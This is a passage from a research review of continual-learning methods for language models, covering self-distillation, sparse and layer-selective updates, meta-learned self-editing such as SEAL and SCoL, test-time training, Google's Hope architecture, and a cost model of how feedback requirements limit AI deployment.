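The fourth setting used a working imitation of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a particular email. The researchers tested only two methods here, a playbook and fine-tuning. The playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B failed every chain longer than one step before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step ones. This shows that weights can store a useful skill, but the small model learned it from another agent's successes rather than from its own mistakes.

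No method did best in all four settings, and the study concludes that the kind of update needed depends on the kind of change. The study used one model and tests of 50 to 128 questions, so its evidence for the exact ranking is weak. The clearest result is that GEPA's rewritten instructions quickly improved performance on one task but lost most of that improvement when the task changed. An office could avoid some of this loss by keeping separate instructions for each job.

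### Self-distillation and its critics

In its original form, self-distillation turns in-context learning into a weight update. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question x and a worked example c, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer y, and training reduces

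the average of log P_student(y | x) − log P_teacher(y | x, c)

over the answers the student writes. The student thus learns to answer without the example as it would have answered with it. Because it trains on its own answers, its weights should need to change less than if it copied an expert's wording. On a test of software tools, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% when it had the worked example.

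The researchers also used articles to teach the model about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. The model got 89% of answers fully correct after self-distillation, 80% after supervised fine-tuning, and 9% after continued pretraining on the articles. The original model scored 91% when it had the right article in its context, so for looking up facts, training the weights worked no better than perfect retrieval. The gap between the two fine-tuning methods was wider on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, where self-distillation scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%.

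When the model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost them with supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to self-distillation training the model on its own answers. Two later studies cast doubt on that explanation.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a related kind of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer. This method is also called SDPO, but it differs from the one in the Berkeley comparison. They trained a model on mathematics, science, software tools and programming in turn. Self-distillation led at first, scoring 56% on mathematics to GRPO's 45%. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34% and its software tools score to 10%, compared with the original model's 49% on software tools. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.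 Both methods train on the model's own answers, so that alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues think a teacher that grades every token also passes on its own errors and habits, which build up from task to task.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argued in November that supervised fine-tuning had been a victim of poor settings. Researchers usually choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. In one test with software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by only one point and saved nine points of earlier ability. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings for both learning and retention, the two methods came out much closer on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model:

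| New task | Supervised fine-tuning: gain / loss of earlier ability | Self-distillation: gain / loss of earlier ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 points | 37.0 / 3.2 points |
| Software tools | 28.5 / 2.7 points | 28.5 / 2.1 points |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 points | 26.7 / 5.4 points |

Self-distillation still did clearly better on the bar exam and worked across a wider range of settings, but it needs about two and a half times as much computation and four times as long. The severe forgetting that earlier studies found with supervised fine-tuning may reflect how the researchers chose the learning rate.

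Tuning is an obstacle for a small firm. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign during training, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that separated harmful runs from harmless ones. Someone therefore has to test the model's old abilities after each trial. Three tests worked as well as nine, but an accounts office would still need someone to run them.

### Twenty facts in a row

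O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested a simpler kind of learning that is closer to remembering the timber rule. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions asked the model to use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by working out whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. (It would melt.)

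In one version, the model trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After training on all twenty facts, the first model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, and the second answered 46%. When the experiment was repeated with different facts, the scores were 3% and 37%. Three kinds of distillation scored in between, at 13% to 31%.

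How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it was taught later facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. When they taught the ten with varied examples, the model answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly, however it had learned that fact. When they used repeated sentences, it answered only 8% to 9% correctly. So an office assistant that learned the timber rule from varied examples could still forget it if the office taught the next ten rules with repeated sentences.

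Even when a model failed every question about a forgotten fact, it usually still gave the sentence stating that fact a much higher probability than before training. The model often answered with something from a later fact instead, which suggests that it may have had trouble retrieving the old fact rather than lost it. However, O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that these facts could be recovered.

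Even with the better version, the model's score on a general test of 100 questions fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty updates. It also answered only about 46% of the harder questions about the new facts correctly from its updated weights. When the researchers instead put an unfamiliar fact in the original model's prompt, it answered 83% of the same kinds of questions correctly. For a set of twenty facts, supplying them in the prompt would therefore work much better than updating the weights.

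These invented facts mostly contradict what the model already knows, which may make them unusually hard to store. Training on one repeated sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so part of the difference may come from the size of the updates rather than the variety of the examples.

### Changing only part of the model

If forgetting comes from weights that several tasks share, it should help to change only weights that the other tasks rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of one million memory slots, of which it uses only a few for each token. Before each update, their method ranks the slots by

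(slot's share of all uses in the new material) × log[(1,000 + 1)/(b + 1)]

where b is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text use the slot. A slot that every batch uses gets a score of zero, because log(1,001/1,001) is zero, so training leaves it alone. A slot that the new material uses often and ordinary text never uses gets a high score. The method trains the top 500 slots and freezes everything else.

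The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, after which its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%. Training all the weights reduced that score by 89%, and LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. Sparse training also taught the model at least as many of the new facts as either of these methods. Few existing models have such a memory pool, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added one to models after pretraining and reported quick learning with little forgetting.

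Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, protect ordinary models in a similar way. Each weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others. Their method lets training change the matrix only along the 1% of directions it amplifies least, yet the model still learned the new tasks. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more weights stayed within about 1% of their earlier general ability, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 30 to 40 points. O'Neill and colleagues tried a different kind of separation, pushing successive updates into directions that overlapped less, but the model remembered earlier facts no better.

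### Using the context to protect the weights

Stephanie Chan, who led the Omniglot study of when transformers learn in context, has suggested that in-context learning could reduce forgetting. In the 2026 ICML talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that a model can make more targeted weight updates if it can tell from its context which task it is doing.

Suppose the assistant starts working for a second building firm, which does charge timber to its purchasing department. If nothing in the training material identifies the firm, the new rule contradicts the old one and overwrites it. If the context makes the firm clear, the model can learn which rule applies to which firm. In the two-weight example, this would be like giving each firm its own pair of inputs and setting them to zero whenever the assistant works for the other firm, so that the two tasks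 no longer overlap. The talk's abstract says that Chan has tested the hypothesis, but it gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much the context helps.

Tasks can also interfere within a context, which is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues theorize that this happens because later tasks outweigh an earlier one, even though the earlier task's information is still there. O'Neill's model may have had a similar problem in its weights, since it answered with newer facts while traces of the old ones remained. If a context mixed up the two firms, it would give the weights the wrong guidance.

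### How many examples the methods used

Good retention doesn't mean that a method learns from few examples.

| Study | What the model learned | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | One fact | 24 varied examples |
| Lin and colleagues | One fact | 64 paraphrases |
| *In-Cell Learning* | One task | 500 sentences |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | One stage | About 500 examples |
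| Shenfeld and colleagues | Recent disasters, from about 200,000 tokens of articles | Questions and answers about five times as long |
| Chavan and colleagues | Scientific reasoning | 9,000 examples used five times, or 45,000 used once |
| Marek and colleagues | Verilog | About 200,000 examples |

These numbers overstate the work people must do to teach a system a single fact. The office manager could state the timber rule once, and a language model could write the 24 or 64 versions. In that sense, a system can store a fact from a single example, provided someone has put the rule into words.

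Examples of a skill are harder to expand in this way. Five corrected invoices don't show which unwritten rule connects them, and if a model guesses the rule wrong and invents 500 more, training will build the mistake into its weights. The studies used hundreds or thousands of examples for skills, and they don't show whether fewer would have been enough. A small firm might take years to collect 500 corrected timber invoices, and it may have changed supplier by then.

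An assistant could work out the rule in its context and check it against later invoices before training on it. Shenfeld's method already does part of this, because the teacher learns in context and the student stores the result. The student can store only what the teacher learned, so better in-context learning would also improve the weight updates.

### Whether the results apply to frontier models

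The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion weights, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Frontier models are probably far larger, and outsiders can't retrain them freely.

Self-distillation should improve with model size because it depends on in-context learning. On chemistry questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points higher with 7 billion weights and seven points higher with 14 billion. Chavan's method also protected larger models better.

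Chavan and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning, models of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion weights lost 30 to 40 points of earlier ability. This seems to contradict the older finding that larger models forget less. But the training was heavy, with five passes over another model's long chains of reasoning. Joshi and colleagues found that a 14-billion-weight model forgot severely with the wrong settings and very little with the right ones, which suggests that gentler settings might have prevented much of the loss that Chavan and colleagues saw. Over this range, the training settings seem to matter more than model size.

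Frontier models also reason at length, but most of these experiments turned reasoning off or didn't involve it. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning. Its answers became shorter, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7%. But Chavan and colleagues found that self-distillation on similar data made the same model refer to a "reference solution" that nobody had given it, presumably because its teacher had seen one.

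To test the accounts office case more directly, researchers would give a frontier model a few corrections a day for a year and update its weights each night. They would compare it with a copy that kept the same corrections as notes, and test both on old and new work. None of these studies comes close. Lin and colleagues taught a small model 1,000 single facts in a row, but the longest sequence of larger tasks has only six stages.

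## Models trained to write their own updates

Most of the methods in the previous section apply update rules that engineers wrote to models that weren't trained for later updates. Meta-learning can prepare a model for them, using an outer training loop that makes later weight updates work better. If this worked at large scale, an assistant could turn a few corrections into a lasting change in its weights without an engineer's help. These methods are therefore the strongest candidates for the new algorithm or architecture that some researchers think AI needs.

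### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, in which a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. To prepare a model for learning facts from short passages, SEAL works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
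2. A temporary copy of the model trains on the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After five attempts at each passage, the researchers keep the list that produced the best copy and discard the copies. They then fine-tune the original model to write lists like the best ones.

The inner loop is the fine-tuning in step 2, and the outer loop is the whole cycle. Once the outer loop is finished, the model can learn from a single new passage using only the first two steps, which don't require any questions about the passage.

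Zweiger and his co-authors tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using 974 questions about 200 passages. In one version they reset the model after each passage, and in the other they trained it on all 200 in one run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and statements by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
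| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and statements by the SEAL model | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Much of the improvement came from writing out what follows from a passage, which Lampinen and colleagues had already found useful. The outer loop added 7.3 points for a single passage and 2.8 points for 200 passages. Asking for longer lists also helped, but the outer loop still added a similar amount.

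SEAL's most quoted result comes from ARC puzzles, each of which shows a few solved examples. The self-edit for these puzzles is a choice of settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how long to train. A Llama model with 1 billion weights learned to make this choice from 11 puzzles. On eight others, 72.5% of its self-edits led to the right answer, compared with 20% before outer-loop training. The model solved none of the eight when the examples were only in the prompt.

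The researchers selected these eight puzzles because the model could solve them after training with human-chosen settings. The same settings worked for all eight, so the model may have learned only one good configuration. With five self-edits per puzzle, 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The experiment shows that an outer loop can teach a model to configure its own training, but it provides little evidence of how many new ARC puzzles the model could solve.

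The outer loop uses a lot of compute because each score requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round for the passages took 750 such trials, or about six hours on two high-end graphics cards. With a frontier model, each trial would need far more compute.

SEAL also forgets. When the researchers taught it eight passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The outer loop had rewarded only success on the current passage, so it had not trained SEAL to retain earlier ones.

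### Rewarding retention

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, added retention to the reward. Their system, SCoL, uses statements that a SEAL model wrote in advance, and trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose where to store them. For each passage, the model names up to 10 of its 28 layers, and only those layers change. The reward is

accuracy on the current passage − average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

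During the outer loop, the model proposes ten sets of layers to update for each passage. The system tries all ten and keeps the best update before moving to the next passage, so the model practises on weights that its earlier choices have changed. After two rounds of 50 passages, the researchers tested the model on a sequence of 100 new passages.

| Method | Accuracy just after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
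|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the passages | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure, applied repeatedly | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always changing the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL retained much more than SEAL, but after it had studied 100 passages, its accuracy on questions about them was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the original model, which had never seen them. Choosing which layers to change for each passage improved immediate accuracy by almost 7 points over always changing the last ten layers, but it improved retention by only 0.4 points.

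This is also an outside test of SEAL, and much harder than its creators' sequence of eight. The collapse to 1.3% may partly reflect the training settings, since Joshi and colleagues found that a lower learning rate can prevent a lot of forgetting. Still, a meta-learned update that works well once can do serious damage when repeated a hundred times.

SCoL did better on a task closer to reading a long file. The model read a document 2,048 tokens at a time, updated its weights after each piece, and then answered a question without the document. Training included no questions, so the reward measured how much more probable the current text became and how much less probable the earlier text became. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, SCoL scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in its context. On 20 documents up to twice as long, the scores were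 37.0% and 35.5%. The samples are small, and the original model scored about 30% without any document, but the results suggest that weight updates can sometimes replace a long context for a model of this size.

### Training on a text while reading it

An ordinary transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so each token takes more work as the context grows. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let their model look back only 8,000 tokens. To retain something of the text that has moved out of view, the model trains on it while reading. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, the weights W change by one step,

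Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (average gradient of the next-token error over the batch)

where η is the step size. A document of 128,000 tokens therefore produces about 128 updates. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and a fixed layer beside each of them protects what the model learned in pretraining.

The outer loop chooses the starting weights W₀. Ordinary pretraining minimises the average of ℓₜ(W₀), where ℓₜ is the error on token t, as if the weights would never change. Tandon and his co-authors minimise the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), the error with the weights the model will have when it reaches that token. In practice, the weights change once per batch. Their method applies the idea behind MAML to ordinary text, treating each document as a task.

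The starting weights matter a great deal. In a small demonstration, the researchers removed attention, so the model's only memory was its weight updates. These updates barely helped when the model started from ordinary weights, but made it almost as good as a model with full attention when the starting weights were meta-learned.

The largest model, with 3 billion weights, predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the input 2.7 times as fast at the longest length. Other fast designs, such as Mamba 2, fell behind as the text grew longer. However, some of the advantage appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will prepare the model for the rest.

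The method loses exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a 128,000-token text, the transformer with full attention found it 99% of the time, while their model found it 6%. An accounts assistant built this way might learn what a firm's invoices usually look like but be unable to quote the number of a particular invoice from March, so it would still need a searchable record.

The model also loses what it learned from each document, because it starts the next one from W₀ again. For that reason, *Nested Learning* classifies this kind of training as a form of in-context learning. A developer could save the changed weights at the end of each day, but the outer loop prepared them for updates on a single document, so they might not remain useful after months of updates on unrelated ones.

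Slow training is another obstacle. The outer loop has to calculate how each update affects later errors, which makes training 3.4 times slower than usual at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining takes place. Tandon and colleagues propose starting from an already trained transformer and using their method only for the last part of training, but they leave this for future work.

### Parts that change at different speeds

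Google's *Nested Learning* tries to fill the gap between learning that lasts for one context and learning that lasts permanently. In a transformer, attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of the model's knowledge, stay fixed after pretraining. The paper's model, Hope, replaces each fixed layer with a chain of blocks that have different update intervals. A block with interval C waits for C tokens and then makes a single change based on all of them:

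θ_new = θ_old − Σ ηₜ · ∇Lₜ, summed over the last C tokens

In an accounts assistant, one block might change after a few invoices, another after a week of invoices and a third after several months of them. If an unusual week at one building site disrupted a fast block, the slower blocks would still hold the usual rules. Because training connects the blocks, the fast one could later recover some of what it had lost.

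Hope also has a fast memory that controls its own learning. As it processes input, the memory generates its own training targets, the size of each step and the rate at which it discards old material. Pretraining sets the starting state of these components. Sutton similarly plans to meta-learn step sizes, but he wants a separate one for every weight.

For the tests of continual learning, the researchers converted two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, by changing only the feed-forward layers and keeping ordinary attention. They trained the converted models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort texts into categories that arrived over time, including 77 types of question from bank customers. They did better than both elastic weight consolidation and the unconverted Llama models, which had the same extra training and used ordinary in-context learning.

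In another test, the models learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu into English from material in their context. Hope matched or beat in-context learning when the models learned one language at a time. When the two languages came in sequence, in-context learning lost most of its benefit, much as Li and colleagues' model confused two tasks in one prompt. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched in-context learning's score on each language separately.

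These results support using several speeds, but only over short sequences. Hope also uses more memory than some competitors, which the paper gives as one reason for not comparing it with Cartridges, the compression method. The complete version, which has no attention, is worse than a transformer at exact recall. It found a long random identifier in a 16,000-token text 25% of the time, and the transformer found it 41% of the time. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on common-sense and language tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer of the same size, but those tests don't measure learning after release.

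Hope's creators have since partly confirmed Bing Liu's doubts about it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) says that Hope's way of storing knowledge can "postpone" forgetting but "is not enough for robust continual learning". This method mainly strengthens knowledge that the model happens to use again, and it doesn't compress new knowledge into a more general form. Hope can still forget when all its blocks update at the same time.

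Behrouz and colleagues' remedy is a regular period of "sleep", when the model receives little or no new input. The model first unlocks unused weights in its slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. It then "dreams" by generating practice material about its recent knowledge and learning by reinforcement which material improves its performance. Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped the model learn facts, learn from few examples and learn continually. Dorovatas and colleagues proposed a similar division between working and quiet periods but did not test it.

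### From written instructions to weights

The remaining methods start with a rule that is already written down. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) requires the written rules and only three sample questions, without answers. The system splits the text into separate rules, picks combinations of them, and writes up to 16,000 new questions to which those rules might apply. It then checks which rules each question requires. The model answers each question with only those rules in its prompt, and a copy of the model learns to give the same answers without the rules.

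In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to price a shopping basket under 30 discount rules with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Training on the three sample questions alone gave 3% accuracy. With 8,000 generated questions, accuracy was 30% when the model was given all the rules while writing its answers and 36% when it was given only the relevant ones. This was higher than the original model's accuracy with all 30 rules in its context. SIEVE also roughly matched in-context learning on 20,000 tokens of rules about trades between basketball teams.

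SIEVE did less well with a long grammar of Kalamang, scoring 24.5 on the 0-to-100 translation scale. This was better than the 15.9 scored without the material and the 19.1 scored by Cartridges, but far below the 44.7 that Claude 2 scored in 2023 from material in its context. SIEVE also depends on the model already being able to use the rules when they are in its context. Llama 3.1 8B priced only 4.5% of baskets correctly with the rules in its context, and 3.4% after training.

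SIEVE is a fixed procedure for turning instructions into training data. It has no outer loop, so it isn't meta-learning. It could put the rule "any payment above £5,000 needs a second signature, except rent" into an assistant's weights, but it couldn't discover the exception for rent from returned payments. Asawa and colleagues taught the models one set of rules at a time and left the study of how updates interfere with each other to future work.

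Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025, does have an outer loop, and it removes training at the time of use. *PRISP* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users, explains the mechanism. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads a description of a task and produces two small matrices, A and B, for each layer it changes. The layer's weights then become

W + BA

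while the original W stays the same. The change is compact. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, they contain about 65,000 numbers between them.

A developer first trains the hypernetwork on many tasks to produce matrices that make the main model better at each one. For a new task, the hypernetwork then needs a written description but no examples, and it produces the update in one pass. The office could save the update as a small file and load it whenever the assistant works on invoices. Deleting the file would restore the original model, so the update can't permanently damage the model's other abilities.

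The idea predates today's chatbots. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used a hypernetwork in much the same way. Recent work extends the idea to other kinds of text. *Parametric Skills* (2026) converts written procedures, like the skills that programming assistants store, into weight changes. *vSFT* (2026) feeds a supervisor's comments to the hypernetwork, so an agent's weights can change repeatedly during a job. This is the closest to the accounts office, where a clerk might write "rent is exempt" on a returned payment.

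Like any meta-learner, a hypernetwork may do badly on kinds of work that weren't in its training, and the office would have to test the assistant to find out.

| Method | What training prepares | What changes at use | What a new task needs | How long the learning lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The ability to write useful training material | A small set of added weights | One passage, or a few solved puzzles | Until later updates erode it |
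| SCoL | The choice of layers | Added weights in up to 10 layers | One passage | Longer than with SEAL, but still with heavy losses |
| Test-time training | The starting weights | Some layers in the last quarter of the network | The text itself | Until the text ends |
| Hope | Starting states and learning rules for its memory | Blocks that change at different speeds | Examples or documents in sequence | Longer in the slower blocks |
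| SIEVE | Nothing beyond ordinary training | All the weights | Written rules and three sample questions | Permanently, unless later training damages it |
| Text-to-LoRA | A network that generates weight changes | A small set of added weights | A written description | As long as the system loads the file |

### Editing weights directly

In a paper that Downes thinks could mark a turning point, Fan and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. The model looked for the cause of its mistakes and edited its weights directly, without an outer loop or ordinary training. The edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it hadn't seen, in a test the researchers had fixed in advance. The work took hours on one graphics card.

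The model could also repair a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged. It found the corrupted part and replaced the values without seeing the originals. The repair used only mathematics problems written in text, yet it raised the copy's accuracy on six tests with images from 7% to 70%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

Smaller models in the same family made no edit or made themselves worse, and only the largest improved. This supports the view that larger models may acquire new ways of learning without a special method. But the experiment doesn't yet show continual learning. Although the model's accuracy rose over its first eight sessions, each edit replaced the previous one, so it wasn't accumulating eight separate lessons. It also improved at solving problems of a given kind, which is different from learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

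### Follow-up work and adoption

Other researchers have built on several of these methods, but few have repeated the original experiments. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) applies SEAL's approach to Qwen3-8B and notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or improves the harness, whereas SEAL's edits only supply training data and settings. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts Hope to image recognition with a simpler form of memory. Neither paper independently tests the main claims about language models. In the strongest such test, competitors compared SEAL with their own method, SCoL, and SEAL performed poorly.

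No test described here used a model as large as those leading companies sell. Tandon and colleagues expect their method to keep pace with full attention in large training runs, based on a trend across five model sizes from 125 million to 3 billion weights. The largest models tested with SEAL, SCoL, SIEVE and Hope had 7 or 8 billion weights. Larger models might forget less and write better training material, but they also use their context better, which makes learning from context harder for a weight update to beat.

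It is unknown whether any leading laboratory uses these methods in its products. Google has the most visible interest. Its researchers developed Hope and the sleep method, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents the sleep method as a new way for language models to retain knowledge, but this doesn't show that Gemini 4 uses either one. Companies reveal little about how they design and train their best models, so their silence isn't evidence against adoption.

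## How feedback requirements limit deployment: a calculation

A system that learns on the job needs feedback on how well it did, whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in its notes. Feedback is a binding constraint if having more of it, or needing less, would let people use a system where they can't now. For example, if unlimited free corrections would make the accounts office's assistant good enough to code invoices, feedback is a binding constraint on that job. More feedback wouldn't help with payments, though, if the firm's bank would still refuse to let software approve them.

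Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that adoption is slow because of what models can't yet do. Companies hire people all the time, and capable newcomers become useful quickly, so he doubts that slow organisations are to blame. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on conditions outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI systems will have to learn by trial and error in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. Both explanations can hold in the same office, since Patel's concerns how much feedback a learner needs and Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns how slowly the world supplies it.

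### A simple model

Let n be the number of feedback items a system needs for a task, D the delay before each result arrives, and h the time an expert spends judging one item. Up to m trials can run at once, and e experts share the judging. Some trials have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so the work falls into R successive rounds. If the trials are spread evenly over the rounds, the total time is

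T = R · ⌈n/(R·m)⌉ · D + n·h/e

where the brackets mean rounding up. Each round has n/R trials. If only m fit at once, the round needs several waves, and each wave takes D. The last term is the time the experts need.

The rounded number is never less than one, so

T ≥ R · D

More copies of the system may increase m, and more experts increase e, but the total can't fall below the number of successive rounds times the delay. This holds even if experts judge some results while other trials are still running, because a round can't start before the previous round's results arrive.

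Cost works differently from time. If k firms share what the system learns, each firm pays for n·h/k hours of expert work.

### Three illustrative cases

The numbers in these cases are invented, apart from the arithmetic.

**Software tests.** A programming agent needs 1,000 attempts, in ten rounds of 100, and testing each attempt takes five seconds. The feedback takes 50 seconds in total if all the tests in a round run at once, or 83 minutes if they run one at a time. No expert has to judge the results, so feedback hardly limits the agent, provided the tests check what the user wants. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first widely used AI products produced output people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

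An expert needs 30 seconds to label an example, and the results are available immediately. The total labelling time depends on how many labels the system needs and how many small tasks the job contains.

| | 20 labels per task | 2,000 labels per task |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 10 minutes | 16.7 hours |
| 500 tasks | 83 hours | 8,333 hours |
| 500 tasks, shared by 100 firms | 50 minutes per firm | 83 hours per firm |

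Working 40 hours a week, an expert could finish 83 hours of labeling in about two weeks, but 8,333 hours would take about four years. This is the difficulty in Patel's example of the laboratory slides. For a single task, even 2,000 labels may be feasible.

To develop a sales strategy, a company has to learn which customers to approach, then what to offer them, what to charge, how to follow up and how to win renewals. Each decision needs a 30-day trial, and each trial after the first depends on the results of the previous one, so the five trials take 150 days however many copies of the AI system run. The copies could prepare thousands of sales pitches on the first day, but they would have to wait for customers to respond.

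A human sales manager who needed the same five trials would also take 150 days. The delay therefore keeps an AI system from learning the job much faster than a person, unless the system needs fewer trials, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using AI for the job. Amodei, who expects existing methods to go very far, accepts this kind of limit in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he allows that even very fast AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

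### How many rounds a task needs

The sales case assumes five rounds, but a better-designed experiment might need fewer. Mathematicians study the simplest version of this problem as a "bandit" problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) counts trials and rounds separately, since a laboratory can test a group of drugs in parallel but has to wait for the whole group's results. Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, prove that a learner that uses few trials needs a minimum number of rounds, which depends on the problem.

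That minimum can be small. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that a number of rounds proportional to log log N is enough to keep losses over N trials near the lowest possible level. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant factor, this is about four rounds for a million trials and five for a trillion. A company that only had to choose the best of ten sales pitches could therefore test them in a few large batches.

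Tasks with many steps are harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case the number of rounds has to grow at least in proportion to

H / ⌈log_b(N·H)⌉

where H is the number of steps in the task, N is the number of trials in each round, and b is the number of features that describe each situation. Take a task with 20 steps and ten features. With 50 trials per round, the expression is 20/3, or about 7. With 50,000 trials per round, it is 20/6, or about 3. A thousand times as many trials only halves the number of rounds.

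The reason is that a learner can't study later steps until it knows how to reach them. Huang and his co-authors give the example of staged medical treatment. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, and doctors then learn little about the next. The limit disappears if the learner can start from any stage or try every combination at once. In the sales case, five decisions with ten options each make 100,000 combinations. Testing each on 200 customers would take 20 million customers, and running more copies of an AI system doesn't increase the number of customers available.

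Safety requirements can add further rounds. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because developers had to limit how much they expanded driving in each round. If each round may cover at most ten times the distance of the last, going from 1,000 kilometres to a billion takes six more rounds, however well the car learns.

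### What better learning would change

| Advance | 500 labelling tasks | Sales strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Few-example learning: 20 items instead of 2,000 | 83 hours instead of 8,333 | Cheaper trials, but still 150 days |
| Retention | The firm doesn't pay again for the same lessons | No second 150 days |
| Pooling among 100 firms | Each firm pays a hundredth | Still 150 days |
| Simulation or prior knowledge that replaces three of the five trials | Fewer labels | 60 days |

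Retention matters more than it appears from the table. If the assistant forgot the task and had to be retaught every month, even 83 hours of labelling would become about 1,000 hours a year. Pooling and few-example learning can partly replace each other, since 100 firms sharing the work of 2,000 labels would each need to supply only 20. Better retention, pooling and few-example learning can all reduce the labelling each firm does, but they don't make customers decide sooner.

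Labels are often not the main expense of automating a task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating these checks would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. At a baker's wage, 2,000 labels would cost only about $400. Labels must therefore be a small part of the system's cost, and few-example learning would help the bakery mainly if it also made a team of engineers unnecessary.

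Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, put such costs into a formula:

cost = fixed cost + cost of data + cost of training + cost of use

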